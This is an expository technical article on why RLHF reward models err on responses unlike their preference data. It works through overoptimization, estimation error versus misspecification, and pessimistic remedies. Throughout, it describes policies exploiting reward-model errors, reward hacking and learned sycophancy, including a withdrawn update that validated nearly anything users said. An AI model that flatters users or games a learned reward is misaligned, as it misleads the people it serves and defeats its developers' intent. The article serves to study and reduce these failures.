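# Reward Model Errors on Responses Unlike the Preference Data: Estimation Error or Misspecification?

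## Background: how reward models are trained and two ways they can be wrong

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the reward model until the responses they preferred tend to score higher. Developers then use the reward model's scores to improve a language model, on far more responses than any annotator could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT helped make it standard in 2022.

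A reward model can be accurate on responses like those annotators compared but make large errors, called extrapolation errors, on responses unlike them. Researchers disagree about whether these errors come from a shortage of data (estimation error) or from a flaw in the model or its goal (misspecification). The distinction matters because the two diagnoses suggest different remedies.

### From comparisons to a score

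Training usually starts from a language model that already follows instructions, called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning terms, a policy is anything that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, from the reference policy or a mixture of models, and an annotator marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record whether this was because of the correct name or the careful advice.

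Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of a group (Lambert and Calandra, 2023, *The Alignment Ceiling*). Pairs are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal answer or score one. The comparison distribution, which is the probability of each pair being shown to annotators, strongly affects what the reward model learns. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse distinctions and miss subtle ones such as truthfulness (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

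A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the labels into something a computer can fit. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Labels can therefore be noisy even when preferences follow this formula exactly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels from this formula, using a large existing reward model to supply the hidden rewards. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones.

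Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. Training then minimizes the loss

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the n pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 costs 0.13, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap costs 2.13, so the wrong rankings dominate the training. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust all the parameters by this loss.

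The training loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a raw score of 4 means nothing by itself. Developers instead check how often the model ranks held-out pairs as the annotators did. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra put the usual agreement rate at 60–75%. The held-out pairs normally come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the test is poor evidence about any other kind of response.

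### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The reference policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

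average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new policy and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a simple form, which Zhao derives:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the optimized policy is the reference policy with extra weight on high scores.

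Optimization leads to unfamiliar responses because that extra weight can be enormous. For example, if the reference policy would give a response only once in a million samples, probably no annotator ever compared it. If the reward model scores that response 14τ above all the ordinary ones, the formula multiplies its weight by e^14, about 1.2 million, and the optimized policy gives it more than half the time, whether or not it deserves its score.

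Best-of-N has the same tendency. If one response in a thousand is of a certain kind, a set of 1,000 samples will include at least one of that kind 63% of the time. If the reward model scores that kind highest, selecting the best of 1,000 raises its share of the output from 0.1% to 63%. Scoring a response too low does much less harm, because another response is selected instead.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) describe a feedback loop in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. The reward model learns from responses generated by earlier policies but scores responses from the current one. As the policy drifts toward responses that the reward model scores less reliably, optimization amplifies the scoring errors.

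### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a learned reward so far that the true reward levels off or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of optimization would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. Its score counted as the truth, or "gold" reward, and it labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized against the proxies by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N the gold score followed the curve

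gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

with α and β constants that depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). For best-of-N the divergence is itself a simple function of N, namely log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on results up to that N and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs the KL penalty worked like stopping early: it did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance from the starting policy.

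Noise in the proxy need not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but the gold score never declines. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold on average. Gao and colleagues therefore expected that the decline came mainly from samples leaving the reward model's training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers for which this is false. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

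*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for training against rubrics, written grading criteria that replace a learned reward model. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces overoptimization to a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

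Aouad and colleagues studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from one fixed reference policy, and for each proxy they looked for the N, up to 8,192, with the highest gold reward. The peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that quantity only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

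### Three sources of error

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online RLHF Book, Lambert calls it an open question which errors in training produce these failures. He lists three sources, based on a 2023 talk by John Schulman: approximation error, estimation error and optimization error. These terms come from learning theory, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives their exact definitions.

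A model's risk is its average loss over the distribution that produces the data. For a reward model, this is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the comparison distribution. Approximation error is the gap between the lowest risk achievable within the model class and the lowest risk achievable by any function. Estimation error comes from having finitely many samples. Training can only minimize the loss on the sample, which differs somewhat from the risk, and the difference vanishes as the number of samples from the same distribution grows without limit. (Jiao and colleagues call this statistical error; *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses the more common name, estimation error.) Optimization error arises when the training algorithm does not reach the lowest possible loss on the sample. Lambert instead uses "optimization error" for errors in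 training the policy against the reward model.

Approximation error and estimation error are both averages over the training distribution, so even a large mistake on a rare kind of response may barely affect them. Suppose one in a million responses in the training distribution is of a certain kind, and a reward model overrates that kind by 10 points. The mistake adds 10²/10⁶, or 0.0001, to the mean squared error. If that kind of response has probability zero, the mistake adds nothing, however large it is. Zhao points out that a function may fit well on average and still behave poorly where the probability is negligible. The standard guarantees cover only average error on the training distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for instance, states its basic bound on a reward model's estimation error for the case without distribution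 shift, where the model is used on the same distribution it was trained on.

### Two meanings of misspecification

A model class is misspecified when no function in it equals the true reward. For example, a reward model whose score must either always rise or always fall as answers get longer cannot represent a preference for medium-length answers.

The objective is misspecified when the labels reflect something other than what the developers want, so that even a perfect fit to them would be wrong. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that in April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update whose training drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update validated nearly anything a user said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

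A larger model might correct a misspecified model class, but if the labels are misspecified, it would only fit them more closely. The experiment by Gao and colleagues partly separates these two problems. It defined a gold model's labels as the truth, so the objective could not be misspecified, yet overoptimization still appeared. The model class could still have been misspecified, because the proxy models were smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to reproduce it.

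Much of the literature distinguishes these two errors less carefully. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit the weaknesses of a "misspecified" reward model, where "misspecified" could refer to either error. Lambert and Zhao describe much the same curves, but Lambert holds that overoptimization is a problem of the metric and not of generalization, whereas Zhao discusses reward hacking as a failure to generalize under distribution shift.

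### Realizability and coverage

Theoretical results about reward models usually rest on two assumptions, one about functions and one about data. The first, realizability, is that the true reward lies in the class of functions from which training chooses. If it holds, the class is not misspecified and the approximation error is zero. But the approximation error can also be zero when the class is misspecified, if the class contains a function that matches the true reward wherever the comparison distribution has any probability but differs from it elsewhere. Zhao regards realizability as a clean mathematical starting point that seldom holds literally in modern deep learning.

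Coverage is how much probability the data distribution gives to the responses a policy would produce, so it depends on both the policy and the data. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so for small N the reference policy's own samples cover its responses well. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and the resulting policy can produce mostly responses that a dataset of any practical size would lack. Tang and colleagues measure poor coverage with a coverage coefficient, which multiplies the reward model's error on its training distribution. Pessimistic methods, which give uncertain responses low scores, also depend on coverage.

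Extrapolation error is hard to classify as either estimation error or misspecification. The usual test is whether more data removes the error, and here the answer depends on where the data come from. Suppose the comparison distribution gives no probability to some kind of response, and the reward model overrates it. Annotators could label unlimited further pairs from the same source and the error might not shrink, as under misspecification. Yet the true reward may lie in the model class, and the labels may express exactly what the developers want. If the developers then collect comparisons that include the missing kind of response, the error can shrink as those comparisons accumulate, as estimation error does.

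## A worked example: a feature that the annotators rarely or never saw vary

A reward with only two features is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the true reward of a response is

r = 2u − v

where u is correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and v is flattery, measured from the level of an average response. The reward model has the form a·u + b·v, so training should find a = 2 and b = −1. The true reward lies in the model class, and annotators' labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so neither kind of misspecification is present. Most of the n compared pairs differ only in correctness. A share s of them differ only in flattery, by one unit.

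### How precisely the data fix each weight

When two responses differ only in correctness, their flattery terms cancel, and the pair fits equally well whatever b is. All the information about b comes from the m = s·n flattery pairs. If annotators prefer the more flattering response in k of them, the part of the loss that depends on b is

−k log σ(b) − (m − k) log σ(−b)

which is lowest at b̂ = log(k/(m − k)). The true chance of preferring the more flattering response is σ(−1), or 26.9%.

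The curvature of the loss around its minimum shows how tightly the data hold the estimate in place. Each flattery pair adds 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197 to it. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is one over the square root of the total:

standard error of b̂ ≈ 1/√(0.197·s·n)

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) calculates the same curvature for any reward that is linear in known features, and uses it to derive a general error bound. In its formula too, a pair adds curvature only in the direction in which its two responses differ.

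| Share s | Comparisons n | Expected flattery pairs | Standard error of b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 0 | any number | 0 | infinite |

Raising the share of flattery pairs a hundredfold helps as much as collecting a hundred times as many comparisons, and it requires no extra labels. The weight on correctness is always estimated precisely. At n = 10,000 and s = 0.001, its standard error is 0.03.

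A standard error of 0.71 is large relative to a true weight of −1. With exactly ten flattery pairs, there is a 2.8% chance that annotators prefer the more flattering response in six or more, in which case the reward model gives flattery a positive weight. There is a 7.4% chance of an even split, in which case it gives flattery a weight of zero.

*Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for a family of regressions that includes the logistic regression used here. If a feature is present in a share ρ of N observations, the error in its coefficient shrinks like 1/√(Nρ), while the errors for common features shrink like 1/√N. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) found the same pattern for rare outcomes, where the variance falls with the number of events rather than the size of the dataset.

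A share of 0.001 would be far too low for agreeableness in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three public preference datasets agreed with the user. Both responses received the same grade in 39.6% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 51.8% in Chatbot Arena and 69.8% in Community Alignment, so agreeableness varied in the rest. But narrower kinds of agreement can be scarce. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena each had at most 100 examples in which the user made an unsupported claim about themselves, out of 18,060 and 12,759 respectively. If annotators judge flattery differently in those cases, a reward model has little data from which to learn the difference.

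### Thin coverage and no coverage

Coverage is low at s = 0.001 and absent at s = 0. For a one-unit change in flattery, Zhu and colleagues' version of the coverage coefficient is 1/√s, which is about 3 at s = 0.1, 32 at s = 0.001 and infinite at s = 0.

If annotators rarely saw the feature vary, more comparisons from the same source eventually correct its weight, b, so the error is estimation error by definition. If they never saw it vary, b drops out of the loss. Every value of b then fits equally well, both at n = 10,000 and with unlimited data, so something other than the labels must determine b. A penalty on large weights (a common form of regularization) sets it to zero. Without a penalty, gradient descent leaves it at its initial value.

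A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which already has leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings, and used them to score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The original language models differed in the same way. Training on about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, as one would expect if thin coverage were the cause. But reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. In a pair of models from another team, the gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team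 had also used a regularizer that preserves features of the original model, so poor coverage need not be the reason.

### The order of limits

Whether more data removes the error depends on what happens to s as n grows. If s stays fixed at any positive value, the number of flattery pairs grows without limit and the standard error goes to zero. To bring the standard error down to 0.1, developers need about 509/s comparisons, which is 509,000 at s = 0.001 and 509 million if one pair in a million is informative. Because this number keeps growing as s shrinks, no single n is large enough for every positive s.

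If s shrinks like 1/n, so that the expected number of flattery pairs is one at every n, about 37% of datasets contain no flattery pair. In about 12%, the more flattering response wins more often than it loses, and b̂ is positive. These percentages are practically the same for ten thousand comparisons and ten million. Dong and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring Nρ to grow without limit. In their example, one observation in a thousand has the feature, and at least 36% of random subsamples of about 1,000 contain no observation with it and cannot yield an estimate.

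Zhu and colleagues use the same device to prove that ordinary reward learning can fail at every sample size. Their example has four possible responses. Annotators compare one pair n − 1 times and another pair once. Only the second pair reveals a weight of −1, and the annotator prefers the worse response in that pair with probability above 0.26. When this happens, the fitted reward model can give its highest score to a response about one point worse than the best. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 for every n greater than one.

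Responses in ordinary language vary in so many ways that, in a dataset of any size, some of those ways probably appear in only one or two pairs. A dataset ten times larger would settle the weights on these features but would bring in new features that appear once or twice. The 1/n case matters for this reason, even though developers do not usually collect data so that a given feature becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

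### A reward model that leaves flattery out

Suppose instead that the reward model has the form a·u, with no term for flattery, so the class is misspecified. The model gives both responses in a flattery pair the same reward. Flattery pairs therefore have no effect on the fit, and the model's error is one point per unit of flattery at any n and any s. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as the case where the true reward depends on unobserved features.

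If the complete model is trained without flattery pairs and a penalty sets b to zero, it also scores responses as 2u, and no test of its scores could distinguish it from the model without a flattery term. Adding 1,000 flattery pairs to the training data moves the complete model's flattery weight to within about 0.07 of the right value but does not change the other model.

Leaving flattery out of the model can also distort the weight on correctness. Suppose every pair sets a right answer against a wrong one, and in a share c of the pairs the right answer is also one unit more flattering. Annotators choose the right answer 73.1% of the time in those pairs and 88.1% of the time in the others. A model without a flattery term can only match the average of the two rates. With unlimited data, its weight on correctness is 2 when c = 0, 1.42 when c = 0.5 and 1 when c = 1. If right answers were always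 one unit less flattering, the weight would be 3. The true reward and the model class are the same in every case, so the weights differ only because of the choice of pairs.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a related general result: if no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the annotators' preferences, the best-fitting one depends on the distribution the responses come from. This effect can reverse a ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which annotators' attention varies and the fitted reward ranks a worse item above a better one, even though the majority is right about every pair.

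Including flattery in the model solves this problem only if flattery sometimes varies separately from correctness. For c strictly between 0 and 1, the two kinds of pair together determine both weights. At c = 1, the data determine only their sum, a + b = 1. The true weights (2 and −1) fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent from zero leads to 0.5 and 0.5, as does adding a very small penalty on squared weights. The reward model then gives flattery a positive weight, although flattery lowered the correct answer's true reward in every pair the annotators saw.

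Bhattacharjee and colleagues see a similar risk in real data. In HH-RLHF, when the user's factual claim was valid, annotators preferred the more agreeable response 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Agreement was appropriate in those cases, but a reward model could learn from them that agreement is good in general.

### What an optimizer does with the wrong weight

If the more flattering response happened to win six of the ten flattery pairs, the learned weight is log(6/4), or +0.41. Suppose developers use this reward model on a newer language model. The newer model is right half the time. Its flattery varies more than in the compared pairs, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and is independent of correctness. The formula for the optimized policy gives the following results, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the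 reference policy.

| τ | Right answers | Average flattery | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.20 | +0.54 | +0.26 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.41 | +0.93 | +0.36 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.81 | +1.29 | +0.15 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 4.05 | +2.64 | −3.05 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks near τ = 1. A single wrong weight causes this overoptimization. At first the policy gains more true reward from correctness than it loses through flattery. Once nearly all its answers are right, it can raise its learned reward further only by flattering more.

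Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under weak optimization, any behaviour changes by 1/τ times its covariance with the learned reward under the reference policy. In this example the covariance is 0.41, and the rule holds at every τ because flattery is normally distributed. The rule also implies that optimization can change flattery only if flattery varies under the reference policy.

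If the reference policy varies in flattery as rarely as the training pairs did, the damage appears only under stronger optimization. Suppose one in 2,000 of its responses has an extra unit of flattery. Optimization raises that share to only 2.8% at τ = 0.1, but to 62% at τ = 0.05. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradient, the usual training method, can be even slower to raise the share. In its simplified setting, wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable responses have little effect on training for a limited time, and the responses must be exponentially more improbable the longer training lasts. The paper's equations also show that raising the probability of one response raises that of others with similar features, so a policy that learns mild flattery may drift towards stronger flattery.

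Developers would probably not catch the wrong weight by testing the reward model on held-out pairs from the same source. With s = 0.001, a model with the correct weights agrees with annotators on 88.06% of pairs, and the model that rewards flattery agrees on 88.02%. On a test set of 10,000 pairs, chance moves the measured accuracy by about 0.3 points.

Real reward models also get the sign of some features wrong, as in the example. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Averaged over five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and at +0.36 with a reward model's. Reward models preferred flattery about as often as people did. Training on extra pairs that penalized each feature cut disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage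 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, hardly changed.

Accuracy is also a weak predictor of the optimized policy's quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation in synthetic experiments, and *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. Shang and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to accuracy counting every wrong ranking equally, whatever its effect on training. When they weighted errors by their likely harm, the correlation usually improved but sometimes stayed weak.

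## The case for estimation error: the data were too thin where it mattered

Researchers who study offline RLHF, where developers learn a policy from a fixed set of comparisons, mostly attribute extrapolation error to a shortage of data. Their theorems assume that the true reward lies in the model class and that annotators' labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the reward model goes wrong only where annotators made too few comparisons. For example, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) attributes overoptimization to distribution shift combined with uncertainty about the reward, and traces that uncertainty to finite data. This view fits the experiments described earlier, in which more comparisons raised the peak of the gold reward.

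### Coverage coefficients

If the true reward lies in the model class, the reward model's mean squared error on the comparison distribution, ε², shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from this standard result and show how much of the error carries over to a new policy. They assume that annotators compared samples from the reference policy. Write e for the reward model's error on a response, relative to other responses to the same prompt. Then

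average of |e| under π = average of (π/π_ref)·|e| under π_ref ≤ √C(π) · ε

where C(π) is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) under π. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and C(π) is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself. For a policy that always gives a response of reference probability p, it equals 1/p.

This bound can be exact. Suppose again that the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 10 points and has no other errors, so ε² = 0.0001. A policy that always gives this response has a coefficient of one million, so the bound is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 10 points, which equals the actual error. With ten thousand times as many comparisons, the bound falls to 0.1.

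If a policy has a finite coefficient, more comparisons from the same source eventually make the reward model accurate on that policy's responses. The reward model's error on those responses is therefore estimation error by definition.

The number of comparisons needed depends on which policies the data must cover. Developers who simply maximize the learned reward could end up with any policy in their class, so the data must cover every one, a requirement theorists call all-policy coverage. Their guarantee then depends on the largest coefficient in the class. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover one good policy.

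Sometimes no dataset can provide all-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a tree of decisions in which every path is a separate policy. With two choices at each of 20 steps, the largest coefficient is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, however the developers spread their data. Text has the same branching structure, with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step.

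### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues work out a pessimistic method for linear rewards. They describe each response by d known features, φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is θ·φ(x, y) for some weight vector θ of length at most B. In a language model, φ could be the output of the last hidden layer. Developers normally train that layer too, but Zhu and colleagues treat it as fixed.

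The method begins with the data covariance

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

where zᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i. For a direction z of length 1, zᵀΣz is the average squared amount by which the compared responses differed in that direction. In the flattery example it equals the share s of flattery pairs.

Maximum likelihood gives the estimated weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around them, the confidence set:

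(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

where f = c·√(κ/n + λB²) and κ = (d + log(1/δ))/γ²

Here c is an unspecified constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The quantity γ is the least curvature a comparison can contribute. It shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, because annotators almost always agree about very unequal responses, so their labels carry little information. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions along which the data varied often and wide in the others.

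To score a policy, the method takes the lowest average reward that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it. If φ̄(π) denotes the policy's average features, this pessimistic value is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·φ̄(π) − f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) φ̄(π)‖

which is the learned reward minus a penalty for poor coverage. The method returns the policy π̂ with the highest pessimistic value.

To bound the regret, meaning the true reward lost relative to the best policy π*, Zhu and colleagues split it into three parts:

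J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

where J is the true average reward. The difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. Nor can Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), because Ĵ never exceeds J as long as the true weights lie in the ellipsoid. That leaves only the amount by which the method underestimates the best policy, so that

regret ≤ 2f·‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) φ̄(π*)‖

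The norm in this bound is a coverage coefficient based on features. If it stays bounded as n grows, and λ is zero or shrinks like 1/n, the regret falls like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The reward model may still overrate many strange responses, but the penalty keeps the policy from choosing them.

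### One misleading label

Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this protection. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example from the previous section, only one comparison, between y₂ and y₃, gives information about the first weight, −1. The other n − 1 comparisons are between y₁ and y₂ and give information about the second weight, 0.1. The table shows what happens for large n when the y₂–y₃ label is misleading, with the penalties computed at c = 1 and δ = 0.05.

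| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 46.5 |
| y₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 46.5 |
| y₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 46.5/√n |

Increasing the weight that explains a single label improves the fit to that label, so maximum likelihood raises the first weight until the weight vector reaches its maximum length, B = 2. The first weight settles at 1.36 instead of −1, and y₁ gets the highest learned reward. The label is misleading 26.9% of the time, so for large n the average loss is about 0.27, well above the 0.1 that the theorem guarantees.

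The pessimistic method avoids y₁ and y₂ at every n because the penalty on them never shrinks. Its loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. But it may need a large n to find the best response. With the constants used in the table, the penalty on y₄ exceeds y₄'s learned reward until n reaches about 216,000. Until then, the method chooses y₃ and loses 0.1.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) traces two kinds of reward hacking to chance labels of this sort. In Type I, a bad response that annotators rarely compared looks good. In Type II, a good response that they rarely compared looks bad. Both analyses concern direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, which fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is log(π/π_ref) times a constant.

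Each example has three responses, one of them rare. Each of the N comparisons includes the rare response with probability 1/N. The chance that exactly one comparison includes it is at least 1/e, or about 37%, and the label on that comparison is misleading 27% of the time, so both happen with probability at least 9.9%. The table shows what DPO does in that case when the reference policy is already the best in the policy class. To isolate the effect of the misleading label, Rashidinejad and Tian assume that the correct parameters of the two common responses are known.

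| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of each common response | 1 | 0 |
| True reward of the rare response | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the rare response before training | 16% | 58% |
| Share of the rare response after training | 33% | 33% |
| Average true reward before training | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Average true reward after training | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The two propositions apply to several methods, with losses above 0.15 for Type I and above 0.1 for Type II. DPO fails in these examples no matter how strongly it penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, which may often produce some responses that annotators rarely compared.

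Neither paper shows that the error would persist with unlimited data from one source. Zhu and colleagues' theorem refers to "a sampling distribution", which suggests a single one, but in the proof the decisive pair's share of the data shrinks like 1/n. Rashidinejad and Tian's probability of 1/N has much the same effect. If the decisive pair made up a fixed 1% of the data, 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 of that pair. The worse response has less than a one in 100,000 chance of winning at least half of 100 such comparisons.

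The theorems support the estimation-error view because the error goes to zero as n grows under each fixed distribution that includes the decisive pair. The phrase "for every n" does not support the claim that more data never helps.

### Overoptimization as sample inefficiency

Huang and colleagues ask whether the data contain too little information to avoid overoptimization, or whether existing algorithms use that information inefficiently. They favour the second explanation, and describe overoptimization as "an issue of sample-inefficiency when offline data coverage is inadequate".

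Their evidence is an algorithm, χPO, that changes one line of DPO. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a policy can make a rare response thousands of times more likely at little cost. χPO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows in proportion to the ratio itself. The average of that ratio is also the coverage coefficient, so the penalty tracks how unreliable the reward model may be on the policy's responses. With a suitable penalty strength, the regret relative to any chosen policy π* is at most a constant times

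√(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which Huang and colleagues regard as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem also assumes realizability: the class must contain the policy that would be optimal under the true reward and the new penalty.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability 1/(2n). Otherwise, it gives a fourth response worth 0. The model class contains two reward functions, which disagree only about which rare response is the good one. For large n, the dataset has about a 13.5% chance of containing neither rare response. Both functions then fit equally well, and training may pick the wrong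 one.

With n = 1,000, a penalty strength of 1/√n (about 0.032) and the wrong reward function, DPO gives the worthless rare response 99.99% of the time. With an equally wrong reward function, χPO gives it 0.8% of the time and the safe response almost always, so it earns close to 0.5. Huang and colleagues call it "hopeless" to compete with the good rare response, whose coverage coefficient is 2n. In their account, a better algorithm prevents part of the loss, but only better coverage can recover the rest.

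Rashidinejad and Tian point out that the guarantee for χPO holds only when the compared responses come from the reference policy, whereas developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses. In their Type I and Type II examples, where the data come from other sources, χPO fails along with DPO over a range of penalty strengths.

### A direction with no data

Most of these theorems concern responses that annotators compared rarely. To see how the theory handles responses they could never have compared, take a direction z in which no pair ever varied, so that Σz = 0. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting λ = κ/(B²n). The penalty for moving along z then follows in three lines:

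f = c·√(κ/n + λB²) = c·√(2κ/n)

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z‖ = ‖z‖/√λ = B·√(n/κ)·‖z‖

penalty = f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z‖ = √2·c·B·‖z‖

The sample size cancels, so the penalty is the same after a thousand comparisons as after a billion. It equals a constant times B, the assumed bound on the weights, times ‖z‖, the length of the feature vector. Changing λ does not help, because the penalty is at least c·B·‖z‖ for every λ.

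The same formula covers thin data. If the compared responses vary by an average squared amount s along a direction of length 1, the penalty is close to c·√(2κ/(ns)) when s is much larger than λ, and close to √2·c·B when s is much smaller. At any given n, the method therefore treats a direction with very little data almost exactly like one with none, and a defender of the estimation-error view could reasonably call missing data the limit of thin data. The two cases still differ as n grows, because the penalty eventually falls for every positive s but not for s = 0.

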